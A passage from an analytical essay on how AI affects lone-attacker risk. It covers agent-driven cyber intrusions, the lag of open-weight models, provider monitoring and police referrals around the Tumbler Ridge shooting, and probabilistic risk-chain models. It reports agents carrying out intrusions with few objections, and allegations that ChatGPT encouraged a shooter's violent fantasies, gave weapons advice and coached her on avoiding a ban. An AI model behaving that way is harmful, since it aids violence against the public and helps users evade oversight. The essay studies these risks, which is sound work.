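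The 12-hour figure may give too dramatic an impression. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, and Anthropic has a reason to play it down. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings at the Washington Post's invitation, thought the researchers had found a significant problem.

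Cathedral's staff were professionals, so the episode is evidence about agents, not novices. Its most useful lesson is that a well-defended organisation can be only as secure as the ordinary software connected to it. A less skilled attacker would benefit too if an agent could find the weak connection.

### How long open-weight models stay behind

Account bans like the extortionist's can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model, so a new ability stays under some supervision for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

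Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that, as of October 2026, open-weight models trail the leading closed models by about six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on the score of the best one, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Lyptus Research put the gap at about 5.7 months in the spring. These estimates come from different tests, so they can't show that the gap shrank and then grew again, but they agree fairly well on about half a year.

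A single test can hide the gap between models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. It trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks, which matters more to someone who wants to break in. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in this field when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

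Half a year gives defenders some time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar models circulate freely. The delay is short for a lone attacker, since most of those in Schuurman and colleagues' study began preparing months or years ahead. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability in two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag holds at six to seven months, open-weight equivalents would arrive in October or November. However, AISI warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

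The extra months of lag mostly protect systems that older models can't get into. They make no difference to a firewall with a weak password, because an old model can already break in.

### Defences and defenders

McKerchar argues that the basic security measures of the past three decades still determine who gets broken into. The firewall campaign supports him, because strong passwords and a second login check would have prevented most or all of it. This is reassuring for any organisation that takes such precautions, but the wider risk remains because hundreds evidently had not.

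Basic security measures may also protect users less than they used to. In a study that Epoch AI published in late October, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Installing updates promptly is normally the best advice for users, but it can't help before the update arrives. Epoch AI's researchers are not novices, but many people could afford $1,000.

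Defenders can use the same models, and they often get the strongest ones first. They also know their own systems and can examine them openly. But a fix doesn't protect a system until it is installed, and small organisations may have no one responsible for installing it. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker can now, at least in theory, adapt to new defences faster than defenders can put them in place. Its evidence comes from the Russian espionage operator, who had built an elaborate system to do this, so it is weak evidence about an individual beginner.

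### Any victim or a particular one

The French-speaking attacker scanned 9,180 systems and took data from 54 of them, or about 0.6 per cent. That is a good result for a thief, who can usually rob whoever is easiest to rob, but at the same rate someone who wanted to get into one particular system would fail more than 99 times in 100.

If q is the chance of getting into any one target, and n is the number of targets that would serve the attacker's purpose, then the chance of at least one success is

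P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Targets that would serve | q = 0.6% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 20 | 11% | 64% |
| 500 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and real targets are not independent. Many of the 9,180 systems may not have had the weakness he sought, and a power station or a hospital could be better or worse protected than those systems. Still, the table shows why a large number of thefts is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. An attacker with 500 acceptable victims already gets in somewhere nearly every time, so better agents hardly change the outcome, but they take an attacker with 20 from probably failing to probably succeeding. Future improvements in agents could therefore matter most for attackers with few acceptable victims, who appear least in today's records.

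Even professionals have had difficulty breaching the specific targets they choose. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the same group would probably do better now.

The distinction between many small crimes and one large one is weaker when victims share a supplier, because an attacker who breaks into the supplier doesn't have to break into each customer separately. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. That attacker was experienced, but similar agents might do a good part of the work for someone less experienced.

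### From access to harm

An attacker who wants money still has work to do after breaking in. The OALABS attacker breached at least 14 companies, and his agent estimated what the stolen data was worth, but nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything. The agents rarely objected to his requests, and did so mostly when he turned to making money, though he eventually got a list of suggestions. A criminal with such a list still has to find a buyer or frighten a victim into paying, and then collect the money without identifying himself. Those stages depend on other people, so an agent can't complete them just by issuing more commands.

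Causing physical damage is harder still. At an energy company, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If so, they had some control over physical equipment, which is more worrying than another stolen database. But a claim by extortionists is poor evidence, and an attacker who can change a setting may not be able to injure anyone with it. That would depend on how the equipment behaves and how fuses, cut-outs and human operators respond. An attacker would have to know these things about a particular installation, and could not practise on it unnoticed.

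The fast, easily obtained feedback that makes agents good at intrusion is therefore mostly missing at the stage that would kill people. An agent can try thousands of passwords, but a single failed attempt to cause a disaster may alert the operators. Most lone attackers in the historical studies wanted to hurt people directly, with methods that needed little skill. Computer intrusion would give them a new ability, but they might have no use for it unless it led to the kind of harm they wanted.

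## Staying undetected: what AI use hides and reveals

Lone attackers have to finish before anyone stops them, and many have failed because they told other people what they meant to do. Some now tell a chatbot. When Chail told his AI companion that he was an assassin, it carried on the conversation, whereas a friend might have warned someone.

An attacker who asks a chatbot rather than other people for help can avoid conversations in which someone might notice the plot, but the chats can leave a written record that the AI company can read. Whether that record helps stop an attack depends largely on whether someone reads it in time and acts on it.

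### Fewer people to tell

Without AI, a would-be attacker who wants advice, practical help or approval has to risk asking other people. A seller may wonder why a customer wants something, the police may be reading a forum where the attacker posts, and a possible accomplice, like those Kwiecień apparently approached, may refuse and report the conversation.

A chatbot can replace some of the advice and approval a plotter would otherwise seek from other people. An agent could replace more of that contact, since it can also deal with others on the user's behalf. No study seems to have examined whether plotters who use AI tell other people less than plotters who don't.

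AI use may prevent fewer leaks than it first seems to, because people also leak their plans for reasons other than needing help. Some want recognition, some are angry, and some may half hope that a listener will stop them. A chatbot might satisfy a few of these wishes, but it might also harden someone's views until they talk about them more at home.

### Who can still notice

A lone attacker who uses AI can be observed by a new party, the AI provider. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says that automated systems flag possible threats or planning in ChatGPT conversations, and trained staff then read the flagged messages in context. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI says it also looks for patterns across long or separate conversations, because a single message may seem harmless. An agent gives reviewers more to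 examine than a chatbot does, because its record includes actions as well as words, but a user who delegates a task may say less about why they want it done.

A provider sees only what happens on its own service, so its most useful step may be to report a user to the police, who can find out whether the user owns a gun, speak to the family and visit the user. OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

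Families and friends know what is normal for the person, which companies and the police can't easily judge. They may notice a change of mood or something strange in the garage, even if the person now confides only in a chatbot. Providers can also alert families. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it deactivates the teenager's account over violence. These alerts don't cover adults, or teenagers whose parents never linked the accounts.

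Controls on purchases don't depend on the plotter saying anything. A licence check applies whether the buyer got advice from a person, a chatbot or nobody, and an order placed by an agent still involves a payment and a delivery. These controls help most against attacks that need restricted weapons or materials, and very little against an attack with a kitchen knife.

Courts and police can also obtain records from the provider. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data between January and June 2026, 620 for other data, and 28 emergency requests. These cover investigations of every kind, not only violent plots. The records can be extensive. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that OpenAI resisted an order in a copyright case to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying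 details removed.

But a court order usually helps only once the police have a suspect. The records obtained can show what an attacker was planning, as the Las Vegas driver's published questions did, or lead investigators to someone who helped. Preventing an attack requires someone to become suspicious beforehand, and the provider may be the only one with a reason to.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at a nearby secondary school, wounded 27 other people and killed herself, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

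OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it to the police because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a report at the time.

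Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back didn't detect her. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

A ban without a report seems a poor response to someone who might be dangerous. The user loses one tool only until they open another account, and they learn that somebody has noticed them, but nobody who could visit them is informed. A ban makes more sense for someone who is merely breaking the rules, and OpenAI evidently thought she was closer to that.

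In the letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a means and a time in the conversation before making a report. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

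In late February, O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force by then, rechecking accounts banned under the old ones could have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar while she was still planning. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. Solomon later said that OpenAI would recheck earlier cases against the new standard, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

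It is uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police would have received it eight months earlier, and if OpenAI's description is right, it would have contained no date or definite plan. They might have taken away a weapon or begun watching her, or they might have spoken to her once and closed the file.

### What the two sides allege

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. People who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their main allegation about the company's decision, which is that OpenAI's own investigators judged the June conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI calls this false.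 Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations plays no role in such cases. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

The two sides also disagree about the chatbot's behaviour. In an amended complaint filed on 8 December, the plaintiffs quote the chat logs and allege that ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, gave her advice about weapons and told her that killing would make her famous. They also allege that she told it about the ban and that it advised her on how to avoid another.

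OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted selectively. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the court filings, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that, after a run of cautious replies, she complained about the new version of ChatGPT and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent, according to the company.

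Both accounts could be largely accurate. A chatbot that refuses 1,800 requests can still answer others that it shouldn't, and a heavy user who cuts back by 90 per cent may still use it regularly. The plaintiffs say she used ChatGPT on the day of the attack. If many of the refusals came on the second account, they also help the plaintiffs, because ChatGPT was repeatedly detecting dangerous requests from a person nobody at OpenAI knew about.

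The legal question is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. It denies having the kind of duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a particular person. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it similarly argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The comparison with a therapist is strained, because a therapist meets each patient and a provider never meets its hundreds of millions of users. It fits better for an account that trained staff had already read and discussed.

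Official investigators have had trouble getting the evidence. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation and ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The investigation was still open at the end of October.

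Much of the record became public only in December, after a federal judge, Jacqueline Corley, rejected most of OpenAI's arguments for keeping it sealed. The company had cited privacy, the police investigation and a law on electronic communications. Corley noted that neither the police nor any provincial agency had asked for secrecy. Her order did not decide whether the allegations are true.

American prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar also had a human confidant. They have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police, even after learning of the first two killings. If true, the allegations suggest that the chatbot had not replaced human contact, and that telling another person protects the public only if that person is willing to report it. They would also make Van Rootselaar a doubtful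 example of a lone actor.

### Few attackers among hundreds of millions of users

Very few users who talk about shooting people will ever attack anyone, which is a reason for providers not to report every such user, even after Tumbler Ridge.

Let b be the share of users who are planning an attack, s the share of those planners whom a system flags, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged users who are really planning an attack is then

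R = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them discuss an attack they are planning. A very good automatic system flags 90 per cent of the 50 and one in a thousand of the other users. Human reviewers read every flagged case and pass on 80 per cent of the real planners and 1 per cent of the others. That comes to 36 planners and about 5,000 other people. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar with any realistic ones.

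| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged automatically | 45 | 500,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Referred after human review | 36 | 5,000 | 1 in 140 |

Even with two good filters, more than 99 per cent of the people reported to the police were not planning an attack. For half of the reports to be right, the reviewers could report only about one in 14,000 of the harmless cases they read. They could get closer to that rate by requiring an explicit and imminent plan, but Van Rootselaar's first account fell short of roughly the same standard.

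Whether 5,000 mistaken reports are too many depends on what the police do with them. If police visits prevent one in four planned attacks, the 5,036 reports prevent nine attacks, or one for every 560 reports. That looks well worth it if each report leads to a short, polite conversation, but much worse if some send armed officers to the home of a harmless person, such as a novelist. Some of the 5,000 people mistakenly reported will also be dangerous in other ways, to a partner for example, so a report that is wrong about an attack can still be useful.

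Reporting users to the police can also harm people who are never reported. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may talk to a chatbot because it isn't a person. If they expect the conversation to lead to the police, they may tell nobody, and so miss any encouragement the chatbot would have given them to get help. OpenAI has treated suicidal users separately for some time. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes a policy of flagging their conversations internally so that they can be offered support. That separation is harder to make for users who talk about hurting others. There is little public evidence on how many people would hold back, so this harm could be small or larger than all the others.

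People who study the problem disagree about what to require of companies. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, wants more openness about how companies decide whether to report conversations, and is wary of sending more of them to the police. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, criticises the lack of rules requiring companies to report violent threats, and points out that the people overseeing safety systems also profit from the product. Openness seems the better place to start, because nobody outside the companies can set a sensible reporting threshold without knowing how many flags the companies review and how often those flags are wrong. But publishing those figures would not stop a company from keeping a real threat to itself.

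### Plots found through AI companies

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure. It also didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many concerned a plot rather than a threat against one person. If OpenAI had 500 million users, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million people. This suggests a high threshold for referral, but we can't tell whether it is the right one.

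OpenAI linked to two news stories in support of its claim. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities allege that for two months he talked to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

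If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer says that he is innocent and that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That objection is serious because a disturbing message can mean something quite different in a role-play that the chatbot encouraged. The case is also an odd example of the third quarter's referrals. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was detained around 20 June, and OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began.

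These cases show that a provider's report can reach the right police force, even in another country, but not that such reports have stopped a mass attack. A prevented attack may well stay confidential, and when the police step in early, it is often unclear what the person would have done.

More information should arrive in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly safety reports, but it has not committed to including error rates or the number of referrals by country. Meanwhile, the company is giving ChatGPT the ability to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause the accounts of people who have several such conversations. These measures could interrupt someone working themselves up to an attack, but they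 could also send that person to another chatbot whose provider knows nothing about the earlier conversations.

### When no provider can see the conversation

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can flag a message, ban an account or call the police, and no company has the conversation for a court to order later. Many people instead use open-weight models through a company that runs them, which could monitor its customers if it chose to. A model run locally is also less likely to refuse, since versions with their safeguards removed complied with almost every request in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot.

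This changes the balance between what AI hides and what it reveals. Suppose that three groups might discover a plot: people the plotter talks to, with probability h; people who notice a purchase, with probability m; and an AI provider, with probability v. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them discovers it is

D = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 − v).

Suppose too that AI use halves the chance of discovery through other people. With invented numbers, the results might be as follows.

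| Plotter's use of AI | Other people (h) | Purchases (m) | Provider (v) | Chance of discovery (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 0% | 46% |
| Closed chatbot | 20% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| Open-weight model at home | 20% | 10% | 0% | 28% |

In this example, using the closed chatbot makes little difference, because the chance that the provider discovers the plot nearly offsets the lost chance that friends hear about it. It would fully offset it if the provider discovered a quarter of plots instead of a fifth. With the open-weight model, no provider is monitoring use, so nothing offsets the loss. Real channels of discovery aren't independent, since a careless person tends to be careless with everybody, and nobody knows the true values. But unless AI use makes people more talkative, moving to an unmonitored model can only make a plot harder to discover.

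Advice from an open-weight model may well be worse, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones and need far more computing power than a normal laptop has. The conversation may also remain on the user's computer, where the police can find it if they have another reason to search. Relatives may still notice warning signs, and most ambitious attacks still require purchases that could draw attention.

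Strict monitoring of closed models could push dangerous users towards unmonitored ones. If OpenAI describes it correctly, Van Rootselaar's announcement that she was leaving ChatGPT shows that a user can react to safeguards by going elsewhere, though not necessarily to an open-weight model. This risk is a drawback of monitoring but a weak argument for abandoning it. Only about a quarter of the attackers in Schuurman and colleagues' sample took any measures to keep their plots secret, and people who are that careless will often use whichever chatbot is already on their phone.

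The public record probably understates how often plotters use open-weight models. Almost all the known cases involve chatbots run by companies. This may be because most plotters use those chatbots, but it may also be because plots involving a private model are harder to find.

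## From one person's uplift to overall risk

How much AI changes the overall danger depends on the combination of capabilities an attacker has, and on how many people want to carry out an attack. Good advice is of little use to a plotter who gives up a week later, and one who persists may still lack the manual skill to get any further.

### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model biological risk as a chain of steps that leads from an actor's intent to a biological event. The actor has to pass every step, and the same idea works for other kinds of attack. If N people have the intent, and pᵢ is the probability of passing step i for someone who has passed all the earlier ones, then

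expected successes = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

The table applies this to 1,000 people with violent intent. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Step | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and better execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Persistence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Execution | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Staying undetected | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
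| Expected successes | 3 | 8.6 | 12 |

Without AI, 500 of the 1,000 get the information they need, 200 of those make a workable plan, 60 keep going, six are able to execute it, and three of those finish before anyone stops them. AI advice makes the first three steps more likely to succeed, but it also makes discovery somewhat more likely, because the provider may notice. The last column also multiplies execution by 1.4, the central estimate from the laboratory trial with novices. The number of successes quadruples, although no single step becomes twice as likely to succeed.

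If almost nobody passes one step, the expected number of successes stays close to zero however many people pass the others. If the chance of passing the execution step were one in 10,000, the expected number of successes among the 1,000 people would be 0.003 without AI and 0.009 with AI advice. Even if everyone had perfect information, a perfect plan and unlimited persistence, it would be 0.05, or one success for every twenty groups of 1,000 people.

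But the hardest step also has the most room for improvement. The probability of getting the information is already 0.5, so it can at most double, while the probability of execution could rise from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which would multiply the total by a hundred. The difficulty of execution is therefore least reassuring for attacks on computers, where agents are making execution more likely to succeed.

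Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that very large gains in information may make little difference to biological attacks while the physical and hands-on stages remain so hard. They think these barriers still hold but that laboratory automation and specialised design software are weakening them, so they treat the reassurance as temporary.

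AI can also change which step is hardest for attackers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, by the research organisation SaferAI, describes a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. In the model, gaining greater control of a machine held attackers back more than spreading to other machines did when they had no AI. With the AI systems of late 2025, spreading to other machines held them back more. Defenders who strengthen their defences only at the step that used to stop most attackers may find that it no longer does.

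### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The formula is exact only if each probability applies to the people who passed the earlier steps. Nobody has measured such probabilities for violent plots. Uplift trials have tested novices on written questions, biologists on plans and undergraduates in a laboratory, so they give separate averages for different groups.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step of an attack can understate the risk. If an attack has two steps and one person in ten passes each on average, multiplying gives 10 successes per 1,000 people. But suppose 100 of the 1,000 are capable people who pass each step with probability 0.55, and the other 900 pass each with probability 0.05. The average for each step is still one in ten, but the expected number of successes is 32.5, about 30 of them by the 100 capable people.

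Dependence between steps can also make AI's effect smaller than it looks. In the first table, AI advice raises the number of people who reach the execution step from 60 to 216. The additional 156 people needed the advice to get there, so they may well be less able than the others. If they succeed at execution half as often as the original 60, AI advice raises the total to about 5.5 successes instead of 8.6.

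The table also assumes one attempt per person. With three independent attempts, the chance of execution would rise from 0.1 to 0.27, and the number of successes without AI from three to about eight. If each attempt carried its own 50 per cent risk of discovery, the number would be only about five. Anterola and colleagues add that some steps can be passed by more than one route. Someone who can try two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, has a 19 per cent chance of passing the step, so a chain that includes only one route understates the risk.

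The number of people with intent may not stay at 1,000 either, because some people lose interest in an attack they think they can't manage. A commenter on SaferAI's work similarly suggests that the number of criminal attacks might shoot up once an attack becomes profitable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios. The number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage per attack all contributed, and none dominated, so a study that measures only success rates would miss much of the added risk. But these estimates come from expert judgement in one scenario and apparently from language models standing in for experts in the others, and SaferAI hasn't yet checked them against real incidents.

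Models of cyber attacks, at least, can be tested against outcomes. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to test a model of them this way. Questioning experts more carefully can make the estimates more precise, but it can't show that they are right.

### People who change method

The chain estimates the number of successful attacks, not the number of deaths. Four times as many successful attacks would mean four times as much harm only if the average attack stayed equally deadly, and AI might change how deadly the average attack is by leading people to choose a different method.

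In another invented example, a hundred attackers each use a simple method that works half the time and kills two people when it does, so the expected number of deaths is 100. AI then persuades ten of them to try something much more ambitious, with a 1 per cent chance of success and 500 deaths if it works. The expected number of deaths rises to 140. But there is about a 90 per cent chance that all ten fail, in which case the expected number falls from 100 to 90. Anyone who looked only at the death toll in a typical year would conclude that AI had made the public slightly safer.

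Switching methods also complicates the case for safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to help with an ambitious attack, some users will give up and others will use a knife instead. The refusal still does a great deal of good if it turns a possible catastrophe into a much smaller attack, but counting every blocked plan as a prevented attack would overstate the benefit. No study of lone attackers seems to have measured how often people switch to simpler or more ambitious methods.

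### Motive and ability

The chain starts with people who already intend mass killing. Most people capable of it have no wish to do it, and this may matter more than any later step.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and suggests that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. The people who want to kill indiscriminately mostly lack the skill and discipline. AI could break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the abilities of an expert virologist.

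Suppose that, out of 100 million adults, one in 100,000 wants to commit mass murder and one in 10,000 is able to do it by some very difficult method. That gives 1,000 people with the motive and 10,000 with the ability. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and it is lower if people with the motive are less likely to have the ability. If AI gave everybody the ability, the number would rise to 1,000 without anyone becoming more violent. If AI gave it to only one in a hundred of those with the motive, the number would be ten.

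The *Base Rate Study* gives the correlation some support, because low self-control was more common among its lone-actor terrorists than among other people, but military experience was also more common among them. The evidence that AI gives people the capabilities they lack is much weaker, at least for biology. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The central estimate from the laboratory trial that summer was only 1.4-fold.

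Amodei considers the best objection to his own argument to be that violent loners may not choose to carry out a biological attack, even if AI makes them able to. Such an attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many attackers have. It might also take months of patience, even with an AI system guiding every step.

He thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, because motives change, ideological terrorists can be very patient, and a single person with the wrong motive would be enough. His example of patience is the September 11 hijackers, but they had an organisation behind them, so they are weak evidence about people acting alone. Better evidence is that many lone attackers began preparing months or years ahead. He still thinks an attack probably wouldn't happen as soon as one became widely possible, but he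 is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

Most lone attackers have chosen simple methods they could already manage, and sceptical terrorism scholars infer that AI will mainly save attackers time. Their past choices are a good reason to expect no great change in the number of ordinary attacks, but a weaker reply to Amodei, who worries about the rare person who would have chosen something worse if they could.

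### Novices and people with some training

Even if AI helps everyone, the extra danger may not come from complete beginners. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, but the likeliest perpetrator of a biological event is still a powerful actor when an attack requires many steps. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the likelier source.

A small disadvantage at each step compounds over many steps. In this illustration, ten strong actors each have a 0.9 probability of passing each step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 0.3 probability.

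| Number of steps | Expected successes, 10 strong actors | Expected successes, 10,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 270 |

An AI agent that reliably took over several steps would in effect shorten the chain, which would help weak actors most. Sandberg and Nelson also find that the hardest step is the main limit on actors, so an agent that took over only the easy steps would change much less.

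Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in creating a new agent of global catastrophe is so much harder than the rest that people with few resources can't complete it, and that AI won't change this. His argument is theoretical, and he has no measurements of how much harder the step is. He presents his paper as a challenge to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to the many weak actors, though they write in their abstract that powerful actors are the likelier perpetrators.

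Many of the experts Righetti interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) thought instead that no single technical step would block every attempt, and that protection comes from several imperfect layers. Both views could be right, since Montague is writing about new biological agents and Righetti's main estimate concerns known ones. If protection does come in layers, testing each layer separately would underestimate the danger of an AI system that weakens several at once.

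Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, also estimated how much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. He considered future AI systems that could coach people in the laboratory and help them produce satisfactory attack plans. His central assumptions about who could then make a virus in a laboratory were as follows.

| Group | Number of people | Able without such AI | Able with it |
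|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

The biologists gain the most in percentage points, but there are few of them. The other two groups each gain about two million capable people. Righetti also assumes that a capable graduate is about three times as likely to attempt an attack as a capable person without such a degree. Multiplying his central figures, graduates account for roughly 70 per cent of the added risk and people without that training for about a fifth. In this model, the typical new attacker has a relevant education and previously lacked a few skills.

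He assumes that capable biologists are about ten times as likely as capable graduates in other subjects to make an attempt without AI, and five times as likely with it. This also seems to conflict with Amodei's argument, in which highly trained people are expected to be the least interested. The two views may be compatible, because biologists could be less violent than average but much more likely to think of using biology if they did turn violent.

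Righetti estimates that such AI systems would raise the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent if nobody took further precautions. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work estimated a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. His estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.15 to 13 per cent for the higher figure. The reviewers' similar estimates add only a little support, because they had read his analysis first.

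Some attackers have advantages besides formal training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats insiders as a separate danger, because someone with legitimate access can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. The review also suggests that well-resourced organisations may gain proportionally less from AI than other users but do more harm with what they gain.

### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

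*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the most direct attempt to connect novices' laboratory performance with the risk of an outbreak. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of novices who would complete the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. The last column of the table shows the AI group's figure divided by the other group's.

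| Median prediction | Internet only | AI and internet | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the forecasts furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because people who do something every day forget how hard it was to learn. But their forecast of the proportional gain from AI was smaller than the superforecasters' and closer to the result. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between groups could also be partly due to chance.

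The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

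The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded and 5 per cent of those without it did. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

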